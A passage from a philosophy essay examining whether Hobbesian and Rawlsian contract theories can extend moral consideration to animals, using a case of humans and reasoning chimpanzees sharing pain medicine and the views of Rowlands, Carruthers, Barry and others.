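| A dose that would spare a human half an hour | Humans 1, chimpanzees 1 | Humans ½, chimpanzees 2 |
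| No dose | Humans 1, chimpanzees 0 | Humans 0, chimpanzees 2 |

Humans gain from a swap only if the chimpanzee can give a human more than the one hour of relief the human gives up. If the chimpanzee has no dose, a human who cares only about humans has no reason to swap. Equal consideration would still require her to treat the chimpanzee, because two hours of relief is better than one.

The stronger side can also make threats. If humans could inflict five hours of pain on chimpanzees, the chimpanzees would be better off handing over their only dose in return for being left alone. Both sides would prefer this to the threat being carried out, but it is extortion. Animal Ethics, an organisation that campaigns against speciesism, points out that a contract based on Hobbes's ideas can justify even slavery, because the powerful have more influence over the terms.

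In *Animal Rights*, Rowlands (2009) explains why such contracts leave animals out. On the Hobbesian view, people accept limits on their freedom in return for help or safety. They gain nothing by including those who are too weak to help or harm them, or who can't understand the terms. Ordinary chimpanzees and dogs fall into at least one of these groups. Dogs do help people, by guarding sheep or finding avalanche survivors, but we can get this help by training and feeding them. In *Why Not Noah's Ark?*, Barry (1989) says it would be "an indulgence in anthropomorphism" to think of a trained animal as keeping its side of a moral bargain.

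Parfit's argument has the same limit. He admits that a few rich and powerful people, who have bodyguards and attendants, might lose from a general practice of helping strangers. Nearly all of us are in the same position in our dealings with animals.

### Choosing without knowing one's species

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the American philosopher John Rawls proposed a kind of agreement in which nobody can exploit their power. He asks what principles people would choose for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", where they know general facts about psychology and economics but not their own class, sex, talents or idea of a good life. Each wants to do as well as possible but cannot rig the rules in their own favour. Rowlands compares this to cutting a pizza without knowing which slice you will get.

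Rawls thought that people in this position would choose equal basic liberties for everyone, and would allow economic inequalities only if these benefited the worst off and were attached to jobs open to all. They know they will be moral persons, with a plan of life and a sense of justice. Rawls thought cruelty to animals was wrong, but in a passage Barry quotes, he put our duties to them "outside the scope of the theory of justice".

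VanDeVeer (1979), in *Of Beasts, Persons, and the Original Position*, suggested settling conflicts between humans and animals with a modified version of Rawls's original position. Russow (1992) sets out VanDeVeer's argument in *Animals in the Original Position*. Rawls has people choose principles without knowing how clever they will be, so that they don't favour the clever. VanDeVeer asks why they should then know that they will be moral persons, since knowing this lets them favour moral persons.

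Rowlands reaches a similar conclusion from Rawls's own reason for hiding talent and class from the people choosing. Rawls thinks being born clever or rich shouldn't determine what people are entitled to, because nobody has done anything to deserve it. Nobody has done anything to deserve being born human or rational either, so Rowlands concludes that the people choosing should not know their species or whether they will be rational.

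For this, a reasoning chimpanzee only has to ask what rules it would want if it were not a chimpanzee. It can answer without imagining what being human feels like, as long as it knows that humans feel pain and that the medicine relieves it. Rowlands also imagines a soul between two lives. God won't tell the soul what it will be next, but lets it choose the moral rules of the world it will enter. The soul has to plan for the possibility of becoming a dog but not a rock, because nothing would matter to it as a rock.

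Barry imagines negotiations aboard Noah's Ark in which nobody knows their own species. He thinks this is hardly stranger than another philosopher's proposal of negotiations among everyone who will ever live. If it is an accident that he is not a slave girl at the court of Rameses II, he says, it is just as much an accident that he is not a corgi at the court of Elizabeth II.

Russow defends Rawls on different grounds. Rawls rejected utilitarianism because he thought it failed to respect people as individuals, and she argues that he had in mind individuals who choose and follow their own plan of life. People behind the veil may therefore assume that they will have such a plan. This would include a reasoning chimpanzee but leave out calves, rats and humans with the most severe cognitive disabilities, though Russow thinks we could have other moral duties to them.

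### Does the veil assume what it is meant to prove?

The philosopher Peter Carruthers accepts a contract theory of morality and denies that animals have moral standing. In *Contractualism and Animals* (1992), he considers the proposal that some people behind the veil should represent animals, as a lawyer might represent a dog named in a will. He objects that nobody would appoint such representatives unless they already believed that animals' interests deserved protection. The contract is supposed to determine who has moral standing, so this belief can't be one of its premises.

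Hiding everyone's species avoids the need for representatives, but Carruthers thinks it would make the theory incoherent. He argues that human beings construct morality so that they can live together, and that if the rules gave animals equal standing, we could no longer explain where morality came from or why we should care about it. In a later essay, *The Animals Issue*, he adds that the veil should hide only what most people already agree is morally irrelevant, which includes race and sex but not species.

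Rowlands replies that the origin of morality doesn't settle whom it covers. Even if morality began with instincts that helped genes to survive, it wouldn't follow that we have duties only to genes. He also thinks that Carruthers confuses two kinds of contract. In a Hobbesian contract, the agreement creates right and wrong. Rowlands uses a Kantian contract to work out what follows from a moral idea we already accept, that everyone deserves equal consideration. Only the people who draw up such a contract must be able to reason, so it can also protect those who can't.

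This is a good answer to the charge of incoherence, but it implies that the veil rests on a moral assumption. Anyone who hides the parties' species has already decided that species should not affect the outcome. People who accept this can use the veil to work out what follows, but it can't persuade someone who thinks species matters.

Carruthers can also explain why race doesn't matter morally without assuming that it doesn't. Members of every race can reject rules that harm them. So could rational Martians or a reasoning chimpanzee, and he would give them full moral standing too. Dogs and babies can't reject rules, but Carruthers argues that rational people would give babies moral standing because parents would otherwise fight to protect them, making society unstable. He thinks attachments to pets are weaker and may not be found in every society.

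This part of his theory has an odd result. Suppose a few dozen chimpanzees in one community gained the ability to reason. They would presumably fight for their mothers and infants as we would for ours, so the ordinary chimpanzees in that community might acquire moral standing while those in the next valley had none. But both groups of ordinary chimpanzees would have the same kind of minds and feel the same pain, so it is hard to believe that hurting one group would wrong them while hurting the other would not.

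### Equal weight or a floor

Animal Ethics argues that if everyone's species were hidden, the people choosing would protect the interests of animals and refuse to let anyone get more benefits just for belonging to a particular group. In the medicine case, that would mean drawing lots between the two strangers.

Liberto (2016) argues in *Species Membership and the Veil of Ignorance* that reasoners who did not know their species would reject Rawls's two principles in favour of something closer to utilitarianism. Basic liberties might look less attractive to someone who could turn out to be a hen, because a hen has no use for freedom of speech but would benefit greatly from being spared pain.

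Whether they would insist on equal weight depends partly on their attitude to risk. Suppose a sick human and a sick chimpanzee each face ten hours of pain, and each of ten doses would spare either patient one hour. Humans own nine doses and chimpanzees own one. If all the owners favour their own kind, the human avoids nine hours of pain and the chimpanzee avoids one. If they share the doses equally, each patient avoids five.

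Someone with an equal chance of being either patient can expect five hours of relief on average under both rules. The economist John Harsanyi used a device like Rawls's, but his people choose whatever gives them the best average result, so they would be indifferent here. Rawls's more cautious people judge each rule by the worst position they might end up in, so they would choose to share. If the human's doses would work twice as well on the chimpanzee, Harsanyi's people would also reject favouritism, because it would give less relief on average.

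VanDeVeer thought that people who didn't know their species might accept less than equal weight for all species. In a passage Russow quotes, he suggested a rule against treating any sentient creature so badly that it would be better off with no life at all, unless it seriously threatens others. Within that limit, each species could be free to favour its own.

The floor would matter a great deal to anyone choosing behind the veil. If they were equally likely to get any life, they would be more likely to become one of the animals killed on American factory farms in a single year than one of the humans now alive. But VanDeVeer's floor is low enough to let a farmer keep a hen in a crowded shed if her life was barely worth living. A cautious person who might become that hen would want a higher floor, and probably also a limit on how far members of other species could favour their own at her expense.

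### Impartial rules and partial conduct

A floor with room for favouritism above it would be impartial in one sense and partial in another. Barry later named these senses in *Justice as Impartiality* (1995). As Elster reports, Barry calls people impartial in the first-order sense if they treat a friend or relative as they would treat a stranger in otherwise the same circumstances. Second-order impartiality applies to principles and rules, which must be ones that people could freely agree to on reasonable terms.

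A mother who buys medicine for her own son first is not impartial in the first-order sense, but the rule that allows this may be impartial in the second-order sense if people would accept it without knowing whose child they would be. In *Why Not Noah's Ark?*, Barry gives the example of people who don't know their nationality. They might still decide that citizens should have stronger duties to one another than to foreigners, because they would rather live in a world with such communities.

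A defender of species partiality could use the same argument, which would be better than pointing out that Nozick's principle treats every species alike. The defender would have to show that people who might belong to any species would want the principle. Such people have good reason to want parents to favour their children, since children do better with someone devoted to them. They also have reason to let a dog put its human companion first, because someone who might become either would want to be able to count on the other.

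It is harder to see what people behind the veil would gain by letting strangers favour their own species. A chimpanzee may be better at nursing chimpanzees than at nursing humans, but equal consideration would already favour its nursing chimpanzees, because it does more good that way. This doesn't apply in the medicine case, where the dose works equally well on both patients. A chimpanzee might also find it painful to pass over its own kind, and people behind the veil would count that pain as a reason to allow partiality. They would also know that real chimpanzees are not attached to chimpanzees they don't know, so the pain might be slight.

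A general permission to favour one's own species would most help the species that owned the most medicine, and would do nothing for Ned, the only living Neanderthal. Someone who might turn out to be Ned or an ordinary chimpanzee therefore has a reason to reject the permission, or at least to limit it to ties, small differences and cases where the two species have about the same to offer.

### Those who could never take part

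Ordinary chimpanzees and dogs can't agree to anything, so an agreement can protect them only through the agents who make it. Carruthers thinks this protection comes from people who care about animals. He compares animals to beautiful old buildings, which their owners may have a duty not to destroy because so many people would be upset. On this view, beating a dog in the street is wrong because it distresses animal lovers, but animal lovers have little ground to complain about factory farms, which they need not think about.

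He admits that this doesn't capture what most of us believe. We think torturing a cat at home is wrong because of what it does to the cat, even if nobody ever finds out.

The veil gives a better result because the people behind it might turn out to be the cat. But neither the cat nor we have agreed to anything, since the choice behind the veil never took place. Imagining that choice can only help us see which rules are fair to everyone they affect. Barry doubts we need even this help. He says that once we accept that bears suffer when people set dogs on them for sport, we already have a basis for condemning the sport. Saying "if I were a bear, I would suffer" adds nothing to what we know about bears and raises puzzles about how I could be one.

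Real agreements could still do animals some good. A human and a reasoning chimpanzee might sign a treaty against experimenting on dogs, and each might keep to it because the other was watching. If the human broke the treaty, the chimpanzee could complain that she had broken her word. To show that she had also wronged the dog, the chimpanzee would have to point to what she had done to the dog, which would have been the same without a treaty.
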